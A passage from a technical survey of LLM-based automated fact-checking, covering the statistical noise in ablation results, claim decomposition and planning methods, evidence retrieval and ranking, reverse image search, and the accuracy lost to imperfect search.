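where $p$ is the accuracy and $N$ the number of claims. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a model that gets half of 164 programming questions right, for which the standard error is 4 points. For AgentFact's 57.0% on 1,436 claims it is 1.3 points. The difference between two such scores, treated as independent, has a standard error of about 1.9 points and needs to exceed roughly 3.6 points to pass the usual 95% test (3.9 points with 1,268 claims). By this measure the text retriever's contribution is beyond doubt and the planner's passes narrowly. The image analyst's is on the line, and the temporary reasoner's falls short.

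Treating the scores as independent is too pessimistic, however, if all five versions answered the same claims. Some claims are easy for every version and some are hard for every version, and this shared variation cancels out when one compares the versions claim by claim. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends paired comparisons wherever possible. For two versions whose accuracies differ by $d$, the paired standard error is

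$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{q - d^2}{N}}$$

where $q$ is the share of claims that exactly one of the two versions got right. If the versions had nothing in common, $q$ would be about 49%. With 1,436 claims, the planner's 4.3 points pass the test for any $q$ up to 69%, and the image analyst's 3.6 points pass up to about 48%. The temporary reasoner's 2.9 points pass only if $q$ is below about 31%. Two versions that differ in a single filter may well be that similar, but the published averages do not reveal it.

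Besides the choice of claims, noise can come from language models giving different answers to the same input and from AgentFact's live searches returning different pages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that, on a set of maths problems, the error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the error from randomness in the models' answers. Xu and colleagues report one score per version, with no spread across repeated runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied here, the unpaired margin would grow from 3.6 points to at least 6, and only the text retriever would pass.

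Macro-F1 fell by 0.016 without the temporary reasoner, but this is inconclusive because a 0.05 change in F1 on the small "unproven" class alone would shift it by as much.

Planning and image analysis probably add a few points each. The temporary reasoner may add something, but that is a modest gain from the repeated evidence filtering that makes AgentFact distinctive. The ablation does not cover all of the filtering, though, because the text retriever removes irrelevant material before the temporary reasoner receives any. It also does not properly test the source-reliability labels. The full system scored 57.8% in the main test with the labels and 57.0% in the ablation without them. Even if nothing else changed between the two, a difference of 0.8 points is well within the noise.

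The ablation has no version that replaces the five agents with a single prompt using the same search tool, so it measures what each task contributes but not whether giving each task its own agent helps. It also has no version that stops the loop after one round. Removing the planner also removes the ability to write a second plan, so the 4.3 points may combine the value of planning and replanning.

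Xu and colleagues also grouped the claims by how many pieces of evidence the human fact-checkers had cited, as a rough measure of difficulty. AgentFact's macro-F1 was lowest for claims with four to six pieces and highest for those with nine or more. Claims with the most evidence often concern widely reported events, where many sources repeat the same facts and a search easily finds them. The groups are small and they claim no statistical significance, but the pattern suggests that AgentFact performs worst when the answer depends on a few particular pages.

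### One agent with a choice of tools

AgentFact's agents always run in the same order, and its image analyst follows the same routine for every post, whether or not the picture is in doubt. Li and colleagues criticise fixed workflows because a fabricated quotation calls for a web search, while a doctored photograph calls for a forensic tool. Making a new plan for each claim solves that problem but takes extra computation every time. Their system, MM-VeriAgent, is a single model that they trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct verdicts and relevant evidence, to choose among nine tools and decide when to stop. On MMFakeBench, a test of image-and-text posts with several types of forgery, training and tools together raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, from 34.3% to 70.4%. This result does not show how much of the gain came from training and how much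 from the tools.

EviScene, from October 2026, also relies on one agent. At each turn the model sees the image and the full record of its earlier actions, writes brief reasoning, and picks one tool. The tools can search the web, open a source page, compare two pictures, or examine part of the image more closely. After a search has identified a place, for example, the agent can go back and read a street sign that had seemed unimportant. AgentFact's image analyst has no such step, because it passes its scores to the reasoner, which works from those. In the invented Talbeck case, an agent like EviScene could have compared the 2011 gallery photograph with the one in the post as soon as it found the gallery.

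EviScene has a different task because it receives an image without a claim, and neither system has been tested against AgentFact on the same claims with the same backbone model. Both search, filter and reason in several rounds without assigning each job to a separate agent. They also start without a written plan and choose each step based on the previous result.

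## What does planning add?

A plan sets what a system will look up before it reads any evidence. In the ablation by Xu and colleagues, AgentFact's planner raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Results from systems with more elaborate planning suggest that a plan mainly helps a system search for facts the claim does not name. However, a plan that splits a claim into parts can lose the connections between them.

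### Questions and programs

The simplest plan is a list of questions. For the claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada, the questions would be where Cameron was born, who directed *Interstellar*, and where that director was born. AgentFact's two lists work the same way, with statements and topics in place of questions. A list leaves the model to decide the order of the searches and how to combine the answers. Order matters here because the model must find the director's name before it can search for the director's birthplace.

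Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, wrote the order into the plan. In their system, ProgramFC, OpenAI's code-writing model Codex sees 20 examples and then turns each claim into a short program. With shortened names, the program for the Cameron claim is:

```
a = Verify("James Cameron was born in Canada")
b = Question("Who directed Interstellar?")
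c = Verify("{b} was born in Canada")
verdict = Predict(a and c)
```

`Question` returns an answer, `Verify` returns true or false, and `Predict` combines the results logically. A second model, Google's FLAN-T5, carries out `Question` and `Verify`. At the third line, the program fills in "Christopher Nolan" and searches again. Nolan was born in London, so the claim is false.

The program helps the search by filling in the name, because a query built from the original claim cannot contain the word "Nolan". Pan and colleagues tested this on HOVER, a set of claims that each require facts from two, three or four Wikipedia articles. They counted how many of the needed paragraphs appeared in the top ten results. Searching step by step beat a single search regardless of how many articles a claim required, and did so by 37.1% on the four-article claims.

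Planning also improved the verdicts. Given the right paragraphs, FLAN-T5 answering in one call scored a macro-F1 of 58.1 on four-article claims, while a majority vote of five programs scored 66.8. On two-article claims, the gain was only 2 points. Planning helped weak models most. On the longest claims, the smallest FLAN-T5, with 80 million parameters, did about as well with a program as the 11-billion-parameter version did without one. If planning partly makes up for a weak model, the gains measured in 2023 may be smaller with 2026 models.

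Errors on longer claims also come more often from the plan itself. Human annotators examined 300 of ProgramFC's errors, 100 for each claim length. For two-article claims, 71% of the programs were correct and the mistake came from executing them. For four-article claims, 77% of the programs were faulty, and 57% had the wrong structure. One claim said that the ghost town of Emery lies near a certain city on the Ohio Turnpike. The program looked up one city near Emery, then checked whether that city was near the one on the turnpike. It should have checked directly whether Emery was near the turnpike city.

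Codex also did poorly when the wording of a claim didn't indicate the steps needed to check it. For example, checking "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop" requires finding two dates and comparing them, but the sentence mentions neither the dates nor the comparison. ProgramFC can only answer true or false, so it cannot label a claim as cherry-picked or lacking enough evidence.

### A false claim made of true parts

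The Cameron program works because the claim really is two statements joined by "and". Other claims depend on a different connection. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LOREFACT*, give the example that Mars rotates more slowly than Earth because it has less mass. Split in the usual way, it becomes:

```
a = Verify("Mars has less mass than Earth")         # true
b = Verify("Mars rotates more slowly than Earth")   # true
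verdict = Predict(a and b)                          # true
```

Both checks are correct. Mars has about a tenth of Earth's mass and takes about 40 minutes longer to rotate once. The verdict is still wrong, because a planet's mass does not directly set its rotation, which depends on factors such as its angular momentum when it formed. Venus has more than seven times the mass of Mars and takes 243 days to rotate. The claim made three assertions, and splitting the sentence into two checks dropped the third, the causal link. Better evidence for the first two cannot correct this. The plan needs another line, such as `c = Verify("Having less mass makes a planet rotate more slowly")`, which returns false.

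Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2025) point out in *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* that false cause-and-effect links are a common reason to reject a claim. Xie and colleagues tested three existing checkers that split text into single facts. On 50 PolitiFact statements containing such links, the checkers overlooked the link in 48%, 60% and 78% of cases.

Their own system checks the link separately. GPT-4o decides whether a statement contains a causal, conditional, temporal or concessive ("although") link, a web search returns three results, and five models vote on whether the link holds. The system detected the link in 94% of the PolitiFact statements, but judging whether the link holds was harder. On a larger set of 5,706 statements from texts written by GPT-4o, it judged 73.7% of the links correctly, counting only those whose type it had identified. About 78% of the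 links in that set are false, so always answering "false" would probably have been slightly more accurate.

Short words such as "not" and "without" can change a claim's meaning. In *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026), the planner has instructions to watch for them and to turn vague terms like "significant" into numerical thresholds before the claim is checked.

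Keeping a claim whole can also cause errors. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the model repeatedly treated a statement with several parts as one unit and accepted it on evidence for only some of them.

### Putting the parts back together

One remedy is to test the split before using it. *PACAR* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), built on gpt-3.5-turbo, tries to rebuild the original claim from its parts and splits the claim again if it cannot. A planner then decides which parts need a search and chooses a prompt specialised in numbers, in telling similar names apart, or in general reasoning. One example claim was that the Australian politician Harriet Shing belonged to the Liberal Party and held the Eastern Victoria seat from 2006. PACAR found that she belongs to the Labor Party and took the seat in 2014.

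In principle, the rebuilding step should expose a missing causal link, but its measured benefit is small. With correct evidence supplied, removing the step lowered macro-F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points across five test sets. Zhao and colleagues credit it with up to 2.13 points, but that figure comes from a run that also removed the specialised reasoning prompts.

*LoCal* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses two evaluating agents after the parts of a claim have been checked. The first tests whether the combined solution is logically equivalent to the original claim. The second takes the opposite verdict as correct and tests whether the solution still holds. In the Mars case, the first agent should detect that "A and B" is weaker than "B because of A". The second should detect that both facts could be true even if the claim were false, so they do not settle it. The agents attach a confidence to the solution,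 and the system revises it over several rounds.

Barik, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Trification*, put the joining steps into the plan itself, which takes the form of a branching graph. Each node is one of four actions:

- SEARCH looks something up.
- REFINE replaces a vague phrase with what earlier steps found.
- THINK draws an intermediate conclusion from several results.
- JUDGE gives the verdict.

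A node waits only for the results it depends on, so independent searches run at the same time. For the Cameron claim, a graph could start with two searches, one for Cameron's birthplace and one for the film's director. A REFINE node would then replace "the director" with "Christopher Nolan", a third search would find his birthplace, and a JUDGE node would combine the results.

Barik and colleagues give the example of a claim that Donald Trump faced several court cases during his presidency and that "these actions" led to fines of over $500 million. A system that searched one step after another confirmed some parts and labelled the whole claim supported. Trification's THINK nodes checked a detail that connects the parts, "during his presidency", by comparing the dates of the cases with his time in office. The dates did not match, so Trification rejected the claim.

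The table shows macro-F1 scores out of 100 for claims where each system had to find its own evidence. FEVEROUS is another set of Wikipedia-based claims.

| System | HOVER, 2 articles | HOVER, 3 articles | HOVER, 4 articles | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 in one call (2022 model) | 69.0 | 60.2 | 55.4 | 63.7 |
| ProgramFC (2023; Codex and FLAN-T5) | 70.3 | 63.4 | 57.7 | 68.1 |
| PACAR (2024; gpt-3.5-turbo) | 73.1 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 72.6 |
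| LoCal (2025) | 72.7 | 64.1 | 61.6 | 68.2 |
| Trification (2025; model not named) | 75.1 | 66.4 | 66.2 | 74.7 |
| Trification without REFINE | 71.2 | 61.6 | 61.0 | 71.3 |
| Trification without REFINE and THINK | 65.6 | 55.1 | 55.2 | 70.6 |

The rows are poor evidence about which form of plan is best. PACAR searched with Google, while ProgramFC and Trification used a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Barik and colleagues describe their backbone only as "a high performance model", so a better model could explain all of Trification's lead. LoCal, which has two evaluators, scored 0.2 to 3.9 points higher than ProgramFC but mostly lower than the older PACAR.

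The last three rows are more useful because they compare versions of Trification with each other. Removing the two joining actions leaves only searches and a verdict, and the average falls by 9 points. On HOVER, this reduced version scored below FLAN-T5 answering in one call. Most of the graph's benefit therefore seems to come from carrying results from one step to the next. These results don't show whether it would catch a false causal link. Pan and colleagues note that claims in both test sets can mostly be split by following their grammar, so the scores largely measure whether a system can follow a chain of references.

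Trification can also redraw its graph when evidence is insufficient, and Barik and colleagues report large gains from this. However, they tested it only on samples of 150 claims that the fixed version got wrong. The fixed version therefore scores zero on these samples, and any correct answer counts as a gain. With two possible labels, random guessing would get about half the claims right. The redrawn graphs scored 28, 42 and 50 on the three HOVER sets and 60 on FEVEROUS. These tests also used live web search instead of the Wikipedia copy, so even the gain above chance might not come from replanning.

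### Does splitting a claim help?

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of splitting claims from the effect of searching for evidence. They split 399 rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 parts. Human annotators labelled each part and marked the evidence sentences relevant to it. Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, then judged the whole claims from different inputs.

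| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The claim and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with human labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with human labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts with the model's own labels, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Parts with the model's own labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

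Even when humans had answered every part and sorted the evidence, splitting claims added only 0.063. A pipeline that instead labels the parts itself and reuses one batch of evidence for all of them corresponds to the last row, which scored well below not splitting. On MMM-Fact, a broader set of fact-checked claims, adding unlabelled parts lowered macro-F1 by 0.067.

Suppose a system splits a claim into four parts, judges each part correctly 90% of the time with independent errors, and calls the claim true only if it judges every part true. It will be right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴) when all four parts are true, and 93% of the time when exactly one is false. Plans that join their parts with "and" therefore lean towards "refuted", and accuracy on a test set of mostly refuted claims would hide that bias.

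Earlier results are mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that when the checker already had the relevant document, splitting claims made almost no difference for GPT-4 and cost two to four times as much. *QuanTemp* (2024) found that splitting numerical claims into questions did help, most of all for claims with conflicting evidence, and attributed this to better retrieval for partly correct claims. The two results are compatible if splitting helps by giving a system more specific things to search for, since a capable model that already has the evidence would then gain little.

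*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. It adds that even a split that preserves truth can lose what a reader would infer from the whole claim. The claim about falling US greenhouse emissions, which is accurate but cherry-picked, has this problem.

### A newsroom's procedures

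Journalists also work from written procedures, which describe how to check a type of claim but leave the particular steps open. For a quotation, the procedure might be to find the original transcript and check the wording separately from the event. SkillCheck, the system in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026), adds procedures like these to DEFAME, the six-stage fact-checking agent from Braun and colleagues.

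The procedures come from two public documents by Agence France-Presse (AFP), its fact-checking stylebook and a page on how its fact-checkers work. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite them as instructions for an agent, without adding rules. They left out editorial policy and tasks that only a person can do. The result is a short instruction file, which explains when and how to use the material, and ten reference files:

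- Three concern the search: splitting claims, writing queries, and rating sources on a four-tier scale.
- Three concern the evidence: comparing independent sources, deciding whether there is enough, and spotting missing context.
- Two cover particular types of claim, statistics and quotations.
- Two guard the conclusion. One requires a search for counter-evidence, and the other sets out how to get from evidence to a verdict.

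At each step, the agent receives the instruction file, a catalogue of the ten files, the claim, the record of the check so far, and a prompt stating whether it is gathering evidence or judging it. It replies with the paths of the files to load, or "None", and the system loads their full text for that step only. For a disputed quotation, it might load the files on queries and quotations while searching, then those on sufficiency and verdicts while judging the evidence. Chen and colleagues chose this over loading every file because models have trouble finding the relevant passage in a very long input.

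They tested the parts on 491 claims from AVeriTeC's development set, with its knowledge store as the source of evidence. Each cell gives accuracy.

| Version | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-4o-mini (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| DEFAME alone | 70.8% | 69.4% |
| With AFP's raw guidelines | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| With the reference files, for retrieval only | 73.8% | 72.4% |
| With the reference files, for retrieval and verdict | 74.8% | 74.2% |

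The raw guidelines added 0.4 and 1.2 points, or about two and six claims. The rewritten version added another 3.6 points for both models. Chen and colleagues suggest that the originals mix broad principles with procedures meant for people, which an agent cannot easily act on. That is plausible, but the 3.6 points combine the effects of rewriting the guidelines and selecting files at each step, and no run loaded all ten files at once to separate the two. Claude Opus 4.7, which rewrote the guidelines, is also much newer than the two models that used its instructions, and could have made AFP's advice more specific than AFP did.

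Guiding only the retrieval stage added 3.0 points with both models. Extending the guidance to the verdict added another 1.0 and 1.8 points, a difference of five to nine claims, which is too few to be sure of. The total gains of 4.0 and 4.8 points were statistically significant in a paired test. The files make every prompt longer, which raises the cost per claim. Using separate instructions for the two stages did no better than using one set for both.

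Three cases show what changed. In the first, the claim was that Trump had made vaccines voluntary in the United States. DEFAME found an order encouraging vaccination and a mandate for the military, and called the evidence conflicting. SkillCheck followed the advice to look for official records and searched for statements and executive orders. This more targeted search found a Defense Department document stating that public health is mainly the responsibility of states and local governments. That made the claim false, because the decision was largely not the president's to make.

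The second case was a claim that Amy Coney Barrett said at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing that she needed no notes because she had seven children and was used to stupid questions. Barrett did hold up a blank notepad, and DEFAME took that as support for the quotation. SkillCheck considered the notepad and the remark separately, found no primary source for the wording, and answered "refuted", which matches the human label.

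Human annotators rated the third claim, that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas, as true. DEFAME accepted estimates of 53 to 54% as close enough. SkillCheck ran six queries aimed at official statistics and found an estimate of 53.52% for 2022 and an October 2020 speech in which President Buhari gave the figure as 52%. It rejected both because neither was direct statistical evidence for 2020, and answered "not enough evidence". A human checker would probably have reasoned that 53.5% in 2022 is consistent with 52% in 2020, because the country is steadily urbanising.

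Chen and colleagues call the Nigerian verdict too conservative. It is also inconsistent with the Barrett verdict. SkillCheck failed to find the source it was looking for in both cases, but it returned "refuted" for the Barrett claim and "not enough evidence" for the Nigerian one. The difference could be justified, because a televised hearing leaves a full transcript, and a remark missing from it was almost certainly never made. But that reasoning holds only if the system searched the transcript, and SkillCheck recorded only that the wording was unverified.

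## How is evidence found, and what limits the search?

A verdict like SkillCheck's on the Barrett remark is limited by the search behind it. After planning, the system writes queries, searches the web or a knowledge store, extracts text from the pages it finds, and ranks the passages so that the best few fit into the model's input. A page lost at any of these steps never reaches the model that gives the verdict.

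### Queries and ranking

The simplest query is the claim itself, but it tends to find pages that repeat the claim, and evidence against the claim may use other words. Some systems therefore search with text written by a model. *Fathom* (Rashid and Hakak, 2025) uses a small open model to generate questions around each claim to widen the search. A team in the 2026 AVerImaTeC competition had a model write imaginary snippets of evidence to guide the search for real ones. It is unclear how much these methods help. Cao and colleagues, who ran the competition, note that some entrants generated questions but did not search with them, and that nobody had systematically compared the types of query.

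Most systems then rank passages in two stages, beginning with shared words. The standard formula, BM25, gives a passage $d$ this score for a query $q$:

$$\text{score}(d,q)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the passage, $|d|$ is the passage's length, $L$ is the average length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. IDF is high for rare words and close to zero for words like "the". A passage scores well if it contains the query's rare words, though each repetition of a word adds less to the score and greater length lowers it.

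Word matching is fast, but it can miss relevant passages that use different words. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, give the example of a biomedical claim containing "inhibits", where the search missed the key sentence because that sentence used "suppresses" instead. The second stage therefore ranks passages by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, giving texts with similar meanings similar lists, and the system keeps the passages closest to the query.

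Usmanova and colleagues compared word matching with two embedding-based systems from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition. On SciFact, a set of biomedical claims, word matching placed 22% of the relevant abstracts in its top five results, against 73% for the better embedding system. In the top 20, word matching led by 81% to 75%. This supports using both, since word matching takes little compute and finds most of the relevant documents, which an embedding system can then move to the top.

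On AVeriTeC, word matching led even in the top five results, with 12.6% against less than 8% for each of the other two methods. This lead may be an artefact, because on this dataset Usmanova and colleagues counted evidence as found if it was close enough to the annotators' evidence by METEOR, itself a word-matching measure.

Similarity has another weakness, which is that the seven passages closest to a claim may be seven copies of one news agency story. Ullrich and Drchal (2026), in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, describe a system that guards against this. It skips the word stage, cuts the knowledge store into segments of 2,048 characters, and finds the 20 segments closest in meaning to the claim. It then picks seven of them one at a time, each time taking the segment with the highest value of

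$$\lambda\,\text{sim}(d,c)-(1-\lambda)\max_{s\in S}\,\text{sim}(d,s)$$

where $c$ is the claim, $S$ is the set of segments already picked, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. Suppose one segment has a similarity of 0.80 to the claim but 0.95 to a segment already in the set. It scores 0.64 − 0.19 = 0.45. A segment with similarities of 0.70 and 0.30 scores 0.56 − 0.06 = 0.50, so the system picks it, although it is less like the claim.

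The position of evidence in the prompt also affects accuracy. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models from 2024 and 2025 with the correct evidence placed at different depths in irrelevant text. The models generally did best when the evidence came at the start or the end. Qwen2.5-7B judged 79% of climate claims correctly when it received only the evidence. When the evidence was four-fifths of the way through the irrelevant text, its accuracy fell to between 33% and 44%, depending on the length of that text.

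### Finding where a picture came from

Human fact-checkers used reverse image search on 67.3% of AVerImaTeC's test claims, according to Cao and colleagues. Ullrich and Drchal's system sends each picture to Google Lens, which returns up to 30 pages, each with a thumbnail of the matching image. A commercial service extracts the pages' text. The system discards pages that seem newer than the claim and keeps the first nine of the rest.

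OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then receives the text of these pages, with a note that each page carried an image similar to the one in the claim. Ullrich and Drchal left out the thumbnails because they worried that the model would confuse so many similar pictures. The model therefore relies on Lens's matches and cannot tell a copy of a photograph from another picture of the same place.

Image search costs $0.003 per picture, and the single call to GPT-5.1 costs $0.013 on average. Extracting the pages can be the largest expense, at up to $0.05 per picture, although Ullrich and Drchal suggest a free tool for this step.

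Cao and colleagues conclude from the competition that systems should use more than one image-search engine, because a single engine often finds no relevant pages. They had used Google Cloud Vision to build the knowledge store, and they present Ullrich and Drchal's use of Lens as an improvement on it. The advice is sensible, but the competition did not measure the gain from adding an engine, and Ullrich and Drchal had no run without image search. They write that they dropped the image-related parts of the store, which lacked source addresses, so they seem to have replaced Google Cloud Vision with Lens instead of using both.

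### Pages without text

A search can find a page whose text cannot be extracted. For the test part of the AVerImaTeC store, Cao and colleagues collected 786,022 addresses through text searches and extracted text from 503,006 of them. The other 36% yielded nothing, mainly because sites restricted access, for instance with a login wall. Some of the extracted texts contained only menus, page footers or cookie notices.

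The winning team, HUMANE, revisited the same URLs with Playwright, a tool that controls a real web browser. A browser can load text that appears only after a page opens, which a simple downloader misses. Using Playwright increased the amount of text by 24.4% for pages about the claim's wording and by 15.7% for pages about its images.

Cao and colleagues list better extraction first among the competition's lessons, but how much it contributed to HUMANE's win is unknown. The percentages count both relevant and irrelevant text, and HUMANE differed from its rivals in other ways, including the model it used and the new questions it generated after each answer.

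### What imperfect search costs in accuracy

Chen and colleagues, who built SkillCheck, call retrieval a major bottleneck. They report that agents reach 54.2–72.8% accuracy with evidence they retrieve and more than 81.6% with evidence that people selected. These figures combine results from different systems. The 72.8% is for DebateCV, in which two agents argue for and against a claim and a third decides. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, July 2025), which describes DebateCV, gives 72.0%. One of the papers cited for the 81.6% figure, by Bernardelle and colleagues, tested models on Wikipedia and climate claims with only two labels, not on AVeriTeC.

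Running the same system on both kinds of evidence gives a fairer estimate. The table shows these comparisons for AVeriTeC. The first five rows come from He and colleagues, who used 500 claims and the retrieval method of a strong 2024 competition entry. The last row comes from Usmanova and colleagues, who used 63 claims and three passages found by word matching.

| System | Human-selected evidence | Retrieved evidence | No evidence |
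|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024), one call | 64.2% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o as judge of a debate | 75.8% | 57.4% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024), one call | 61.4% | 45.6% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on AVeriTeC, one call | 80.4% | 70.2% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained as judge of a debate | 83.4% | 72.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), one call | 87.3% | 38.1% | 81.0% |

Imperfect search lowers the 2024 models' scores by 10 to 18 points. Usmanova and colleagues found similar gaps of 14 to 22 points for two Llama models across four datasets. But human-selected evidence alone does not take a model past 81%. Untrained GPT-4o reached only 64.2% with it in a single call, so weighing the evidence is also difficult.

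These gaps are probably larger than the loss caused by search alone, because AVeriTeC's annotators also condensed the pages they found into questions and answers. A system with perfect search would still have to do this condensing itself.

The Opus row is odd because the model did far better with no evidence than with retrieved evidence. Usmanova and colleagues blame poor retrieval, and the 49-point gap between retrieved and human-selected evidence is too large to be chance, even with 63 claims. But the prompt may have contributed. Their published prompt for the Llama tests tells the model to choose "not enough evidence" when the evidence is insufficient. If Opus had the same instruction, it would have been right to give that answer after reading three useless passages, even where it knew the truth. The 81.0% may also partly reflect fact-checks that Opus saw in training, because AVeriTeC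 has been public since 2023.

Bad evidence can also make smaller models less accurate. On ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media posts with scientific abstracts, adding retrieved evidence lowered the accuracy of the two Llama models by 19 and 24 points. The search often returned the wrong abstracts because the posts and the relevant abstracts have few words in common.

The upper end of Chen and colleagues' range is out of date. SkillCheck, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model from 2026, reached 76.9% with retrieved evidence. That is still 10.4 points below the table's best result with human-selected evidence, although that result comes from only 63 claims.

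### Following facts through a graph

All of these methods match a query to a text. A knowledge graph instead stores facts as triples, each made of two things and the relation between them, such as (*Interstellar*, director, Christopher Nolan). A program can move from one fact to the next without guessing how a page words it. Gong, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking*, built WKGFC, which runs on GPT-4o and searches Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, before the web.

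WKGFC builds a small part of the graph, called a subgraph, by repeatedly expanding it and pruning it:

1. A language tool picks out the names in the claim, and Wikidata's search service matches them to entries.
2. Two query templates fetch the relations that lead into and out of each entry.
3. GPT-4o ranks these by relevance to the claim, keeps the best four and drops the rest.
4. The process repeats from the newly reached entries, up to four steps from the start.

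For the claim about the birthplaces of James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar*, the graph search would start from Cameron, the film and Canada. Expanding the film returns links such as its director, cast and composer. Pruning leaves the director, Nolan, and the next expansion finds his birthplace, London. ProgramFC needed a written program to carry Nolan's name into a second search, but the graph search finds the name by following a link. Checking one claim this way takes up to 16 graph queries and 21 model calls, before any web search.

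Gong and colleagues decided against having the model write one exact graph query for the answer, because that assumes the answer is in the graph, and for news claims it often isn't. When WKGFC's agent judges the subgraph insufficient, it can expand the subgraph further or write a web query for the missing information. It then filters the web results, turns the useful sentences into triples or notes, and adds them to the subgraph. WKGFC treats web evidence as less reliable than evidence from Wikidata.

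The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of true claims and the share of false claims that a system gets right. A system that always gives the same answer scores 50%. FIRE is a 2025 system that alternates web searches with reasoning. LIAR-New is a set of PolitiFact claims.

| Version | FEVER | HOVER | LIAR-New | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without evidence | 55.3 | 63.8 | 60.1 | 61.5 |
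| FIRE | 90.6 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| WKGFC, main results | 91.9 | 72.8 | 81.3 | 73.2 |
| WKGFC, as given in the ablation | 91.9 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| Graph only | 72.3 | 56.3 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| Web only | 79.6 | 66.2 | 68.9 | 72.4 |
| Graph and web, without the agent's choices | 85.4 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 69.4 |

Gong and colleagues report different scores for the full WKGFC system in their main results and their ablation on HOVER and LIAR-New, without explaining why. The difference matters most on LIAR-New, where WKGFC beats FIRE by 8.5 points in the main results but trails it by 2 points if the ablation score is correct. Using the lower scores would cut WKGFC's average lead over FIRE across all seven test sets from 5.4 points to 3.5.

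The graph clearly helps on FEVER, whose claims come from Wikipedia sentences about the kind of facts that Wikidata stores. It adds almost nothing on AVeriTeC's real-world claims, where web search alone scored 72.4 and the full system scored 73.2. Two more correct answers on true claims would close that gap. Adding the graph without letting the agent choose its steps scored lower than web search alone. The task was also easier than AVeriTeC's usual one, because Gong and colleagues removed claims without verifiable evidence and counted partly true claims as false.

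Their analysis of wrong verdicts fits this reading. In 75% of the errors on AVeriTeC, the agent still needed the web after expanding the graph, and in 72.5% it used all its permitted steps without reaching a confident verdict. On FEVER, by contrast, the agent settled for a wrong answer from the first subgraph in 65% of errors.

### Evidence out of reach

Some evidence is missing because nobody has published it yet. In the invented Talbeck case, a checker working on the morning of the post could have found the 2011 photograph, but the engineers' report that the dam was intact would not have existed yet. Checkers can therefore check old pictures with new captions immediately, but may have to wait to check a claim about a new event.

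Benchmarks mostly don't test whether systems can find evidence for very new claims. Their claims come from published fact-checks, and a knowledge store includes the annotators' own sources. In the AVerImaTeC competition, six of seven systems scored higher on the 22 claims from after January 2025 than on older ones, and Cao and colleagues suggest that evidence on recent events is easier to find. But these recent claims were up to a year old at the time of the competition, so the result gives little evidence of how systems would handle a claim that is an hour old. Evidence for older images can also be hard to find. Ullrich and Drchal found that Lens returned nothing for many pictures from around 2022, and it often failed on graphic images as well.

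The right verdict for a claim with no evidence yet is "not enough evidence", and current systems are bad at giving it. HUMANE got no credit on any of the about 21 test claims with that label, and the runner-up scored 5%. Credit also required matching the annotators' evidence, so HUMANE may have picked the right label for some of these claims.

Other evidence exists but is blocked. Many of the pages that Lens found for Ullrich and Drchal were Facebook and Instagram posts, which do not allow automated extraction, so their system dropped them. This is a serious gap in a tool meant to trace viral pictures, because the earliest copy may be one of those posts. Unless the system records the failed extraction, its reasoning model cannot distinguish a blocked page from one that never existed.

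Search results also change as engines update their indexes and sites edit or delete pages. On a fixed collection, the accuracy of the two competition systems that Usmanova and colleagues tested on AVeriTeC varied by less than 0.2 points between repeated runs. Results on the live web may be less stable. When Chen and colleagues tested SkillCheck there on 199 claims, with a date limit on every search, it beat DEFAME by 5.6 to 7.0 points, depending on the model. If a new system is tested next year, any difference between its score and those scores could partly reflect changes in the web. Saving every page that a search returns would let others repeat the reasoning on the same evidence, but not the search.

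## How is evidence filtered?

One AgentFact plan can bring back as many as 60 web pages, and most of them will not help. Passing them all to the model that gives the verdict is risky because models are not good at ignoring irrelevant text. Bernardelle and colleagues tested this by burying correct evidence in unrelated text from the Wikipedia article on llamas. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, judged 83% of climate claims correctly from memory and 84% when it received only the evidence. When the evidence sat four-fifths of the way through an 8,000-token prompt, the score fell to 44%, far below what the model achieved with no evidence.

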